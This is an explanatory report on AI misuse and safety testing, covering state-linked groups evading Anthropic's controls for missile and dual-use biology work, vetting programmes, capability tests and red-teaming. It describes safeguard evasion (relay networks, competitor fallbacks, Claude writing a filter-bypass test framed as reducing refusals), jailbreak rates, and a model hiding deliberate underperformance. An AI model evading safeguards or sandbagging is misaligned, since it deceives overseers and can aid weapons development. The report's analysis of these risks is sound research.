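How much Claude helped depends largely on whether the group could have found engineers elsewhere. Anthropic did not name the group, but SecurityWeek's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that the Iran-backed Houthis control the area. JNS's *Anthropic reveals Yemenis vibecoding ballistic missile guidance* infers from the ballistic missile project that the group was probably Houthi, and adds that the Houthis have already fired ballistic missiles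 at Israel and Saudi Arabia. If the group was Houthi, its engineers might have had experienced colleagues or foreign advisers to ask, in which case Claude mainly saved them time. An isolated group with hardware but no programmers might have had no guidance software without Claude.

Anthropic could not settle this from the conversations, and it acknowledges having only a limited view of the programme. The group could also still benefit from some of the help after the ban, because the simulation toolkit it had built ran without Claude or MATLAB, a commercial program that engineers use for such work. An estimate of uplift that covered only the period up to the last conversation would leave out the group's later use of the toolkit.

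### Why OpenAI and Anthropic reached different conclusions

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that threat actors were adding AI to their existing methods. It found no evidence in its three cyber cases that its models had given anyone new offensive abilities. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored groups and individuals.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the companies define uplift. OpenAI asked whether its models had given the actors anything they could not have got from public resources. One Russian-speaking malware developer got harmless-looking pieces of code from ChatGPT after it refused openly malicious requests, and probably assembled them elsewhere. By OpenAI's standard, this gave the developer no new capability, even if it saved weeks of searching and debugging.

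Anthropic also counts savings in time and labour. Suppose that attacking a small clinic takes $5,000 of skilled work and brings in $2,000 on average, so criminals don't do it. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the average attack makes a $1,500 profit, and such clinics become worth attacking. The harm could be very large even though the criminals use no new technique. Anthropic similarly writes that AI lowers attackers' costs and leaves their potential earnings largely unchanged.

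OpenAI's and Anthropic's findings nearly agree when both are judged by OpenAI's standard. Anthropic found that none of the cyber operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. Some cases are borderline. In one, a hacktivist used Claude to develop an attack on a flaw in WordPress, the website software, and broke into at least four sites with it. The flaw was undocumented, but breaking into websites through software flaws is an old method.

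The samples differ too. OpenAI noted that the Russian-speaking developer had not used its models to run any attack tools, and that it couldn't verify what happened outside its platform. Of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 80% had misused Claude Code, an agent that can run commands. A company with such an agent can watch some of the attacks happen, while a company that only has chats will mostly see people asking for code. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases for publication, so the published cases are more likely to show large effects.

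The reports' dates only partly explain why their findings differ. Anthropic reported GTG-1002's largely autonomous attacks only a month after OpenAI's October report, so some attackers were already well beyond what OpenAI had described. In February 2026, OpenAI still emphasised that threat actors typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

Better models probably made the later attackers more capable, but agent software also spread over the same months, and the published cases don't show how much each contributed. If both companies applied both definitions to the same case files, they could at least find out how much of their disagreement is about facts rather than definitions.

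## How can a developer tell a weapons programme from legitimate biology?

Investigators may have a user's whole conversation about biology and still not know whether the work is meant for a weapon, because so much biology is dual use. Misuse is easier to recognise when someone breaks into a retailer's network or writes guidance software for a missile. In early 2012, US officials gave the virologist Michael Imperiale two draft papers about altering a lethal bird flu virus in ways that might let it spread among humans, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). The officials had funded the research because they thought it vital for pandemic preparedness, but a foreign government considered one of the drafts too dangerous to send by post or email.

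A user's stated purpose is limited evidence of their intent, because a skilled weapons scientist can ask for much the same help by presenting it as vaccine research. Anthropic therefore treats open malice as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated.

A scientist may also be sincerely mistaken about the purpose of their own work. Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, who became its first deputy director and defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after they were promoted to an inner circle. If Biopreparat's staff had used Claude, an investigator reading their chats would mostly have found people honestly describing what they believed was civilian research.

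### Two cases that the classifier restricted

Anthropic published five biology cases in September 2026 but did not name the countries or institutions. The first began with the blocked grant application that led investigators to a covert platform for biologists. The application concerned the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever for weeks or months. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Biologists call this gain-of-function research because it gives an organism new or stronger properties. Such research can help them develop vaccines and treatments.

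The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to work at a military research institute, which was one of Anthropic's main reasons for investigating further. In the New York Times story *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

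On their own, military ties are weak evidence of a weapons programme, since armies also study diseases that could infect their soldiers. Suppose 1,000 groups do risky virus research and five of them secretly work on weapons. If three of those five have military ties, and so do 100 of the other 995, then about 3% of the groups with military ties are working on weapons. That is about six times the rate for all 1,000 groups, which is enough to justify investigating a group further but not accusing it.

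The closer look showed that many of the platform's users were virologists working in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform relayed their requests through the United States and used a zero-data-retention service to hide the content. Its developers had also built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. In May, Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected.

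The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was building the platform using consumer subscriptions under new identities, while its customers still reached Claude through partners that offered zero data retention. The developer also wrote a test that sent forbidden biology prompts through the service and failed if any reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the developer had described the task as reducing excessive refusals.

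The chikungunya research continued as well. Claude helped to edit its results, so Anthropic inferred that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. The new documents emphasised that the altered viruses had lost functions. This may have described the experiments accurately, or the researchers may have chosen the wording to avoid attention.

In the second case, also from May, a researcher was studying how a bird flu virus adapts to mammals and causes disease beyond the lungs. The virus has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it doesn't yet spread efficiently between people. The research could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone make a dangerous strain. The researcher connected through a rented American server from a region the developer doesn't serve, and used an email address with an automatically generated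 username at a privacy-focused service. The researcher's institution seemed credible, and the group probably had physical samples of the virus.

Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so all of the researcher's thousands of messages went to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical, but it included designing the study, interpreting data and deciding which experiments mattered most. "Clerical" seems to understate this help, although a weak model may do those tasks badly.

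### Three cases that it let through

Claude gave much more help in the third case, which involved orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox and mpox viruses. One customer of a reseller network used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour. Claude contributed the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan.

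The laboratory wanted to find out which viral genes disable part of the immune response, and to confirm that the virus becomes less harmful without one of them. Researchers can use this knowledge to weaken a virus for a vaccine, but it is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen the genes' effect. The classifier didn't block the work, which focused explicitly on weakening the virus.

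The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom molecules and to write software that generated improved versions of them. The stated aim was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the atlas also covered molecules that cause paralysis, some of them related to toxins under export control. The work was part of a state-supported programme, and international compliance assessments had already raised concerns about research on this class of toxins in the same location.

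The other researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme, mostly with therapeutic aims. The work included part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus. When writing quarterly progress reports with Claude, the researcher asked it to keep the identity of these agents vague. That is suspicious, although a scientist might also do it to hide unpublished results from rivals.

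Anthropic's classifier hardly interfered with either project because it is designed to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Both projects involved specialists working on new molecules that could become medicines or poisons.

Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases because the researchers were in unsupported regions. It could therefore act without deciding whether the work was medicine or weapons research. If the same scientists had worked in a supported country, Anthropic would have had to decide with very little evidence.

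### How far the evidence goes

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse. Anthropic doesn't say how many were in the second group or how it chose the institutions, so readers can't calculate how common worrying research is. The result still suggests that a disguised account is weak evidence of a weapons programme, because anyone who uses Claude from an unsupported country has to hide their location, whether they study breast cancer or nerve toxins.

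Anthropic claims that institutions linked to states of concern are doing significant dual-use research, often knowing that it is dual use, and routinely evade Anthropic's controls to get Claude's help. It does not claim that the scientists in the five cases intended harm, or that the cases are evidence of an imminent biological threat to which Claude is contributing.

Two outside experts who reviewed the findings before publication were less cautious. Volz reports that Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, spoke of "bad actors". Both claimed more than the cases support, unless they saw evidence that Anthropic has withheld.

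### Would vetting the users help?

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. Classifiers would still guard the most dangerous content. Identity checks and information about institutions would help establish who has a legitimate need, and stored data would let investigators look for misuse afterwards.

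Developers have a strong reason to look beyond the text of a request, because a classifier that reads only the question cannot tell a vaccine researcher from a weapons researcher if both would type the same one. The developer must refuse both or help both unless it knows something else about them.

It is less clear that vetting would have changed much in the five cases. The bird flu researcher was already limited to weak models, and the chikungunya platform had a competitor's model to fall back on. An identity check on Opus 5 might have stopped the orthopoxvirus application, but Anthropic reserves a stronger model, Mythos 5.1, for vetted users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as the public Fable 5.1 with different safeguards. When a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5.1, the service can pass it to Opus 5, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude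 Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). A user in a supported country could therefore still reach Opus 5, the model that wrote the application, without vetting.

A developer can also verify people's identities more easily than the purpose of their work. Biopreparat's scientists could have supplied real names and degrees and a sincere account of their research. In the earlier example, refusing every group with military ties would exclude three of the five weapons groups and about 100 harmless ones. The two weapons groups with civilian addresses would still pass. Vetting would work better against resellers and people with invented identities, who would have to find a real institution willing to vouch for them.

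Determined users may also recover some of what a developer withholds. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to approximate restricted biological tools using published papers and open-source software. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the research organisation RAND argues that no single safeguard can stop an actor from trying to develop weapons with AI, and recommends combining limits on access with screening for the precursors a weapon would require, detection of misuse, and deterrence. Some of these measures would work even against someone using a model that no company monitors.

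### What the restrictions cost scientists

Blocking biology queries mostly affects legitimate researchers, because they far outnumber people seeking weapons. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* explains that Fable models block professional biology and drug development queries, so biologists and chemists have to use the Opus models. Anthropic is setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and has enrolled the first participants. IntuitionLabs describes Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists as invite-only.

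Anthropic reduced some of the unnecessary blocking in August 2026 by rewriting the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier and retraining it. This cut the number of harmless biology queries that the classifier diverted by about 85%, according to Park, writing for Forkast. The change mainly helps people with questions about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5 afterwards, and that Anthropic deliberately kept a safety margin that blocks some low-risk questions.

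Switching models can also spoil a study. If a laboratory asks a model to classify 10,000 gene variants and a second model handles 600 of them, differences between the models may look like differences between the variants. IntuitionLabs, which advises life-science companies, suggests recording the exact model and every switch.

Other developers acknowledge similar drawbacks. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. xAI has warned that refusing routine biology requests can hinder health workers and disease-monitoring programmes as well as researchers.

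*Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (2026), Summarised Essays' condensed version of an essay by an anonymous biologist, goes further. It argues that all technology is dual use, so Anthropic must prove that AI in biology has an unusually bad balance of harm and benefit before restricting it. The five cases, published three months later, don't prove that, since Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them led to harm. The demand is reasonable for research on venom painkillers, but much less so for research on viruses that could start a pandemic, because waiting for proof might mean waiting for an outbreak.

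Scientists in unsupported countries have no legitimate way to use Claude. A virologist there who wants help with a local epidemic can use another model or break Anthropic's rules, and breaking them makes the work look suspicious. Weber defends this kind of exclusion. He says Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons, and he wants to deny their researchers these models. His argument doesn't depend on what any particular scientist intends, so it applies equally to the ordinary civilian projects that made up most of the 30-day sweep.

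Access by country can also change suddenly. The US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend Fable and Mythos in June 2026, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Turner's *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* describes the company preparing to restore worldwide access to Fable 5 after the government lifted export controls. A laboratory that relied on Fable could have lost access for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

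### How OpenAI and Google choose whom to trust

OpenAI offers biologists two main routes to its models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the company's general models, and *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) covers a specialised model for biology and drug discovery. Google works through partnerships, described in Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026).

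| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| What vetted users get | General models for biology research, or GPT-Rosalind | Google DeepMind's latest AI systems, for work such as designing vaccines |
| Who can get access | Organisations that pass a review; GPT-Rosalind began with US business customers in April 2026 and opened to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September | "Trusted partners"; Google had formed more than 15 partnerships with government bodies, biosecurity organisations and research groups in the year to July 2026 |
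| Conditions | Verified identity and affiliation, approved uses, and controls against dishonest insiders | The July announcement lists none |

An approved laboratory may still employ somebody dangerous, so OpenAI's conditions for its general models require the laboratory to name a person responsible for insider threats and to tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised access or misuse. The reporting requirement works only if the laboratory notices the problem and is willing to report it. A state institute running a weapons programme would not report itself, so OpenAI has to catch it at the application stage or through its own monitoring.

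Google's safety framework treats access for trusted partners as "low-risk" restricted release rather than public deployment, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). This makes the choice of partners especially important. A well-known public health agency is an easy choice. So are the 17 US National Laboratories, for which Google Cloud announced accelerated access, beginning with a research assistant called AI co-scientist. A small university laboratory with a good idea but no government contacts would find it harder to tell from Google's announcement whether it could qualify.

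Google gave vetted cybersecurity experts first access to its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon. For biology, Google DeepMind plans to work with the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab and explore trusted access to its leading Gemini models, Hindustan Times reported in November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed up to £200 million to the lab.

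## How do tests and red teams show what a model could do in the wrong hands?

Developers restrict their strongest models because they believe the models could help someone cause severe harm. Most of the evidence for that belief comes from tests, which check three separate things: whether the model can do a dangerous task, whether it helps a person do the task, and whether the safeguards stop people from getting that help.

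Testers use automated tasks to measure a model's ability, controlled trials to measure how much it helps people, and red-teaming to measure its safeguards. They use all three because the results can differ. Suppose a gang that extorts hospitals can get into a network but can't find the backup server. A model might reach the server by itself in a test, yet give the gang instructions that none of its members could follow. Or its instructions might be easy to follow, but available only to someone who got past its refusals.

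### Can the model do the task?

In most capability tests, a program gives the model a task and checks the result. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. These challenges are easy to repeat, but each covers only a few skills, while a real attack combines dozens.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the test covers the part that the hospital gang finds hardest.

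In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. The April version had failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment.

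Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would put the newer one at least this far ahead about 18% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. Because the attack is so long, a small improvement at each step could double the completion rate. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that finished 3 times in 10 would succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time, and one that finished 6 times in 10 about 98.4% of the time.

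AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, because the test network had no defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI is building harder tests with active defences.

### How hard did the testers try?

A model's score depends on elicitation, including how many tokens the testers let it use. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

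AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated network, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. For another set of tasks, AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over several years. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks, but not the sixth. Without the limit, which would not constrain a criminal with a large budget, it solved the sixth every time too.

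Refusals can also hide a model's ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's most capable widely released model, records that Astra correctly answered 63% of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI's warning level was 80%. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%.

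The adjusted score is an upper bound, since Astra might have got some of those questions wrong. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. If Astra had answered the refused questions as accurately as the other 44, it would have scored about 86%, still above the warning level.

Developers can avoid this problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained not to refuse. OpenAI did this for its hardest biology tests. But this training can change more than the model's refusals. On one test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, so OpenAI used the higher score.

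A test can also overstate a model's ability if the answers were in the model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In one task, it couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unknown flaws.

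All these methods assume that the model is trying to do well, and OpenAI found that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance when told to.

### Does the model help a person?

Researchers measure uplift directly by randomly dividing people into two groups, giving only one group the model, and comparing the groups' results. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group did better because its members were more skilled.

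Human uplift trials are expensive, and of the seven companies compared in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported one by mid-2025. It gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The trial tested whether Claude improved the plans, but not whether anyone could have carried them out.

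Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, in a real laboratory. They gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before the researchers assigned the groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers switched on.

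The participants worked on tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core steps were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

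| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | No significant difference |
| Kept cells alive and growing | 68.8% | 55.3% | Narrowly missed statistical significance |
| Success on a typical task, estimated from all the tasks together | About 1.4 times as likely | Baseline | 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 times |

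The results don't show that the models helped people complete the core sequence, but so few people completed it that two more successes in the group with models would have put that group ahead. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate without models, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. In groups of this size, that is roughly 14 successes against 31, an easily detected difference. If a model had raised the success rate from the observed 6.6% to about 12%, the result would have been statistically significant only about 36% of the time, so the trial could easily have missed an effect that large.

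The estimate of 1.4 uses more of the data, because it combines results from all five tasks and allows for differences between participants. The researchers' statistical model gave an 86% chance that the AI models helped on a typical task. However, the researchers chose this analysis after finding that the main result was unclear, and the interval includes the possibility of no effect. The estimate is better evidence against a huge effect than for a small one, because an average improvement of more than 2.6 times is unlikely.

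Other results also suggest that the models helped somewhat. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more participants reached the step with models than without. Participants with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

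The trial may understate the help a determined attacker could get. Participants couldn't study outside the sessions, 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph for advice, and developers have since released stronger models. It may also overstate how close a novice could come to making a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

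The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models, helped fund the trial. The funders could comment on the design but didn't control it, and the researchers registered their main outcome measure in advance, which limits how far anyone could have steered the result.

### Do the safeguards stop people?

Red-teamers start with requests that the safeguards should block and look for a jailbreak, a way of presenting a request that gets it past the safeguards. They then check whether the answer would help an attacker, because a jailbreak that confuses the model may produce only nonsense. The developer fixes what it can, and the red-teamers try again. They worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without changes, because thousands of people could copy one that a single person found.

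Staff, outside specialists and programs can all do this work. The tests of Astra in September 2026 used all three.

| Who tested | Effort and access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mainly with automated attackers | At least 200,000 GPU-hours; much of the testing had access to Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies | Known jailbreaks and variations on them produced no successful exploits on the benchmark; new ones did get help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections |
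| Four private red-teaming organisations | Could see which stage of the safeguards blocked a request; OpenAI gives no total for their hours | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | A set of harmful and harmless biology requests | The safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the harmful requests and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones |

A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI processor, so 200,000 of them would keep a thousand processors busy for more than eight days. That is a large effort and only part of OpenAI's testing, but OpenAI doesn't say how many new jailbreaks it found or how long each one took. The total would be much less reassuring if testers found a jailbreak every GPU-hour than if each one took 100,000 GPU-hours, which few criminals could afford.

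The four outside organisations' lack of success is also hard to interpret. Suppose they tried 300 unrelated attacks and none worked. Up to about 1% of such attacks could still work, and at that rate an attacker who tried a thousand would probably find one. OpenAI's criteria required a jailbreak to unlock forbidden behaviour without making the model much less capable, so the testers might have obtained some forbidden answers without reporting a severe jailbreak.

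SecureBio found that the safeguards let through about 17% of the requests they should have refused, compared with about 34% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also blocked nearly 5% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

OpenAI argues that one forbidden answer isn't enough, because someone making a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help. Suppose an attacker needs answers to ten questions, each with a 17% chance of getting through. If the attacker can ask each question only once, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 1 in 50 million. If they can rephrase each question up to ten times, it rises to about 19%. (This treats the attempts as independent, which flatters the safeguards if one jailbreak works for every question.)

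The argument therefore depends on stopping people who keep trying. OpenAI reviews accounts that pass certain risk levels and can restrict or ban them. An attacker who spreads the questions across many accounts, as the reseller networks do, would be harder to stop.

### How does a score become a decision?

No test includes a novice making a real weapon, so developers can't directly measure whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI instead chooses an "indicative threshold" for each test, a score that would count as evidence that the model had reached the capability threshold. The company considers practical laboratory skill one of the main bottlenecks for novices trying to make biological weapons, so it tests whether models can solve the problems that come up in a laboratory.

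| Biology test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in well-known published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The threshold for obscure practical knowledge is the score that experts' most common answers would earn. On the other tests, it is roughly the score that only a fifth of the experts beat. Astra passed three of the four thresholds after the adjustment for refusals, and OpenAI treated it as High for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI described this as a precaution that further laboratory trials could change. That reservation is reasonable, because Hong and colleagues found that models that did well on similar tests were of limited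 use to novices in a laboratory.

OpenAI's most serious rating of Astra concerns cyberattacks. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

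- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

Part of the evidence came from experiments in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser. The experts then realised that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and took full control of it within 12 hours.

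Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, found a large improvement, though its results were less dramatic. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra didn't break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges.

Differences in elicitation may explain some of this gap. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. Even so, success against one browser and one operating system is limited evidence about "many" critical systems. OpenAI appears to have chosen the more cautious interpretation, which is sensible because underestimating the model could put a powerful attack tool in public hands.

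OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite the Critical rating, because its leadership decided that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. One reason was that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

Under Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. In its public model summaries, Anthropic (2026) treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

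Anthropic placed both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 between the two thresholds, but gave Opus 5.5 broader safeguards, which also limit access to biology research abilities that could be used for good or harm. It considers Opus 5.5 much more capable than Opus 5 at the work of developing new weapons, so it tightened the protections before the model reached the next threshold. The decision therefore depends less on exactly where that threshold is set.

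The wording of the CB-2 threshold has also changed, in what Anthropic calls a clarification. It once referred to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' policies, a model now meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

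The new wording looks harder to meet. A model that made a team of competent experts much faster could fit the old description without being able to replace the world's best specialists. For example, in June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2.

### Do the results support the conclusions?

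In 2025, critics complained that developers published high scores on dangerous tasks and then declared their models safe enough to release, without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. If a model beats most virologists at virology questions, readers need to know what score would have worried the company and why this one didn't. Readers who agreed that a model was safe enough to release sometimes had to rely on other evidence, such as the model's similarity to its predecessor.

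Similar complaints followed the release of Opus 4.6 in 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, argued that if a model does extremely well on every test for a dangerous ability, the company should either presume it has the ability or find better tests. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* objected that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 people inside the company to judge whether the model had crossed a threshold for autonomy. That threshold concerns what a model can do by itself rather than misuse, but the objection applies to any threshold whose tests have become too easy for the model.

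OpenAI's report on Astra answers much of this criticism in its assessment of whether the model could help novices. It identifies a bottleneck, sets a score for each test, explains where the score came from, and treats the model as dangerous when the results are high. Readers can disagree with any of these steps, which was difficult when companies left them out.

OpenAI makes a weaker case that Astra falls short of Critical for biology. It used four tests of skills that might help an expert design a new pathogen, such as predicting how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve. It set the thresholds partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that most thresholds were difficult to set. Astra would still have missed all four if each had been a tenth easier to reach, so small errors in the thresholds don't matter much. Whether the tests measure the right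 skills matters more, and OpenAI plans to keep revising them.

Anthropic judges its smaller models largely by comparing them with stronger ones. Opus 5.5 did not reach CB-2, and Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are less capable on most tests, so Anthropic concludes that they didn't reach it either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 likewise begins by comparing the model with Fable 5, which Opus 5 does not surpass overall. This approach greatly reduces testing. Anthropic assessed Haiku 5.5's knowledge of biological and chemical weapons with automated tests alone, without experts or human participants. But if Anthropic has misjudged its strongest model, it may have misjudged the weaker ones too.

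The summary for Sonnet 5.5 gives one more concrete reason, that the model struggled with long, open-ended research tasks. It doesn't specify how well the model would have had to do to reach CB-2. Anthropic makes a broader argument in its Risk Reports, which go beyond the capability tests in its system cards and which it expects to publish every three to six months. A reader who wants to check a release decision may therefore need both the system card and the Risk Report.

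### From "the model cannot" to "the safeguards hold"

As models have become more capable, it has become harder for developers to argue that a release is safe because the model can't provide dangerous help. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would give significant help with biological weapons, so it released the model under stronger protections, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). By September 2026, OpenAI was releasing a model that it believed had reached its highest danger level for cyberattacks.

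Safeguards can greatly affect what someone could do with a model in the wrong hands. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, for example, differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic says the 5.1 versions have the strongest overall cyber abilities of any model it has released.

OpenAI measured how much its restrictions limit Astra. In tests that asked for a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under its ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the setting for approved security workers. Someone who steals an approved worker's account may gain most of that extra capability, so OpenAI requires extra account security before anyone can use Daybreak Blue.

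The two arguments fail in different ways. A claim that the model can't do something is wrong if the testers didn't try hard enough, or if a later version improves, as Mythos Preview did within weeks. But as long as the claim is true, nobody can use the model for that purpose, even if they steal it. A claim that the safeguards hold can become false a week after release if somebody posts a jailbreak online.

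Developers that rely on safeguards therefore have to keep testing after release and watch for attacks that the red teams missed. When a safeguard fails, the developer can repair it or withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos on the US government's orders in June 2026, but it cannot do either for a stolen copy.

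## How reliable are the tests when the model can influence them?

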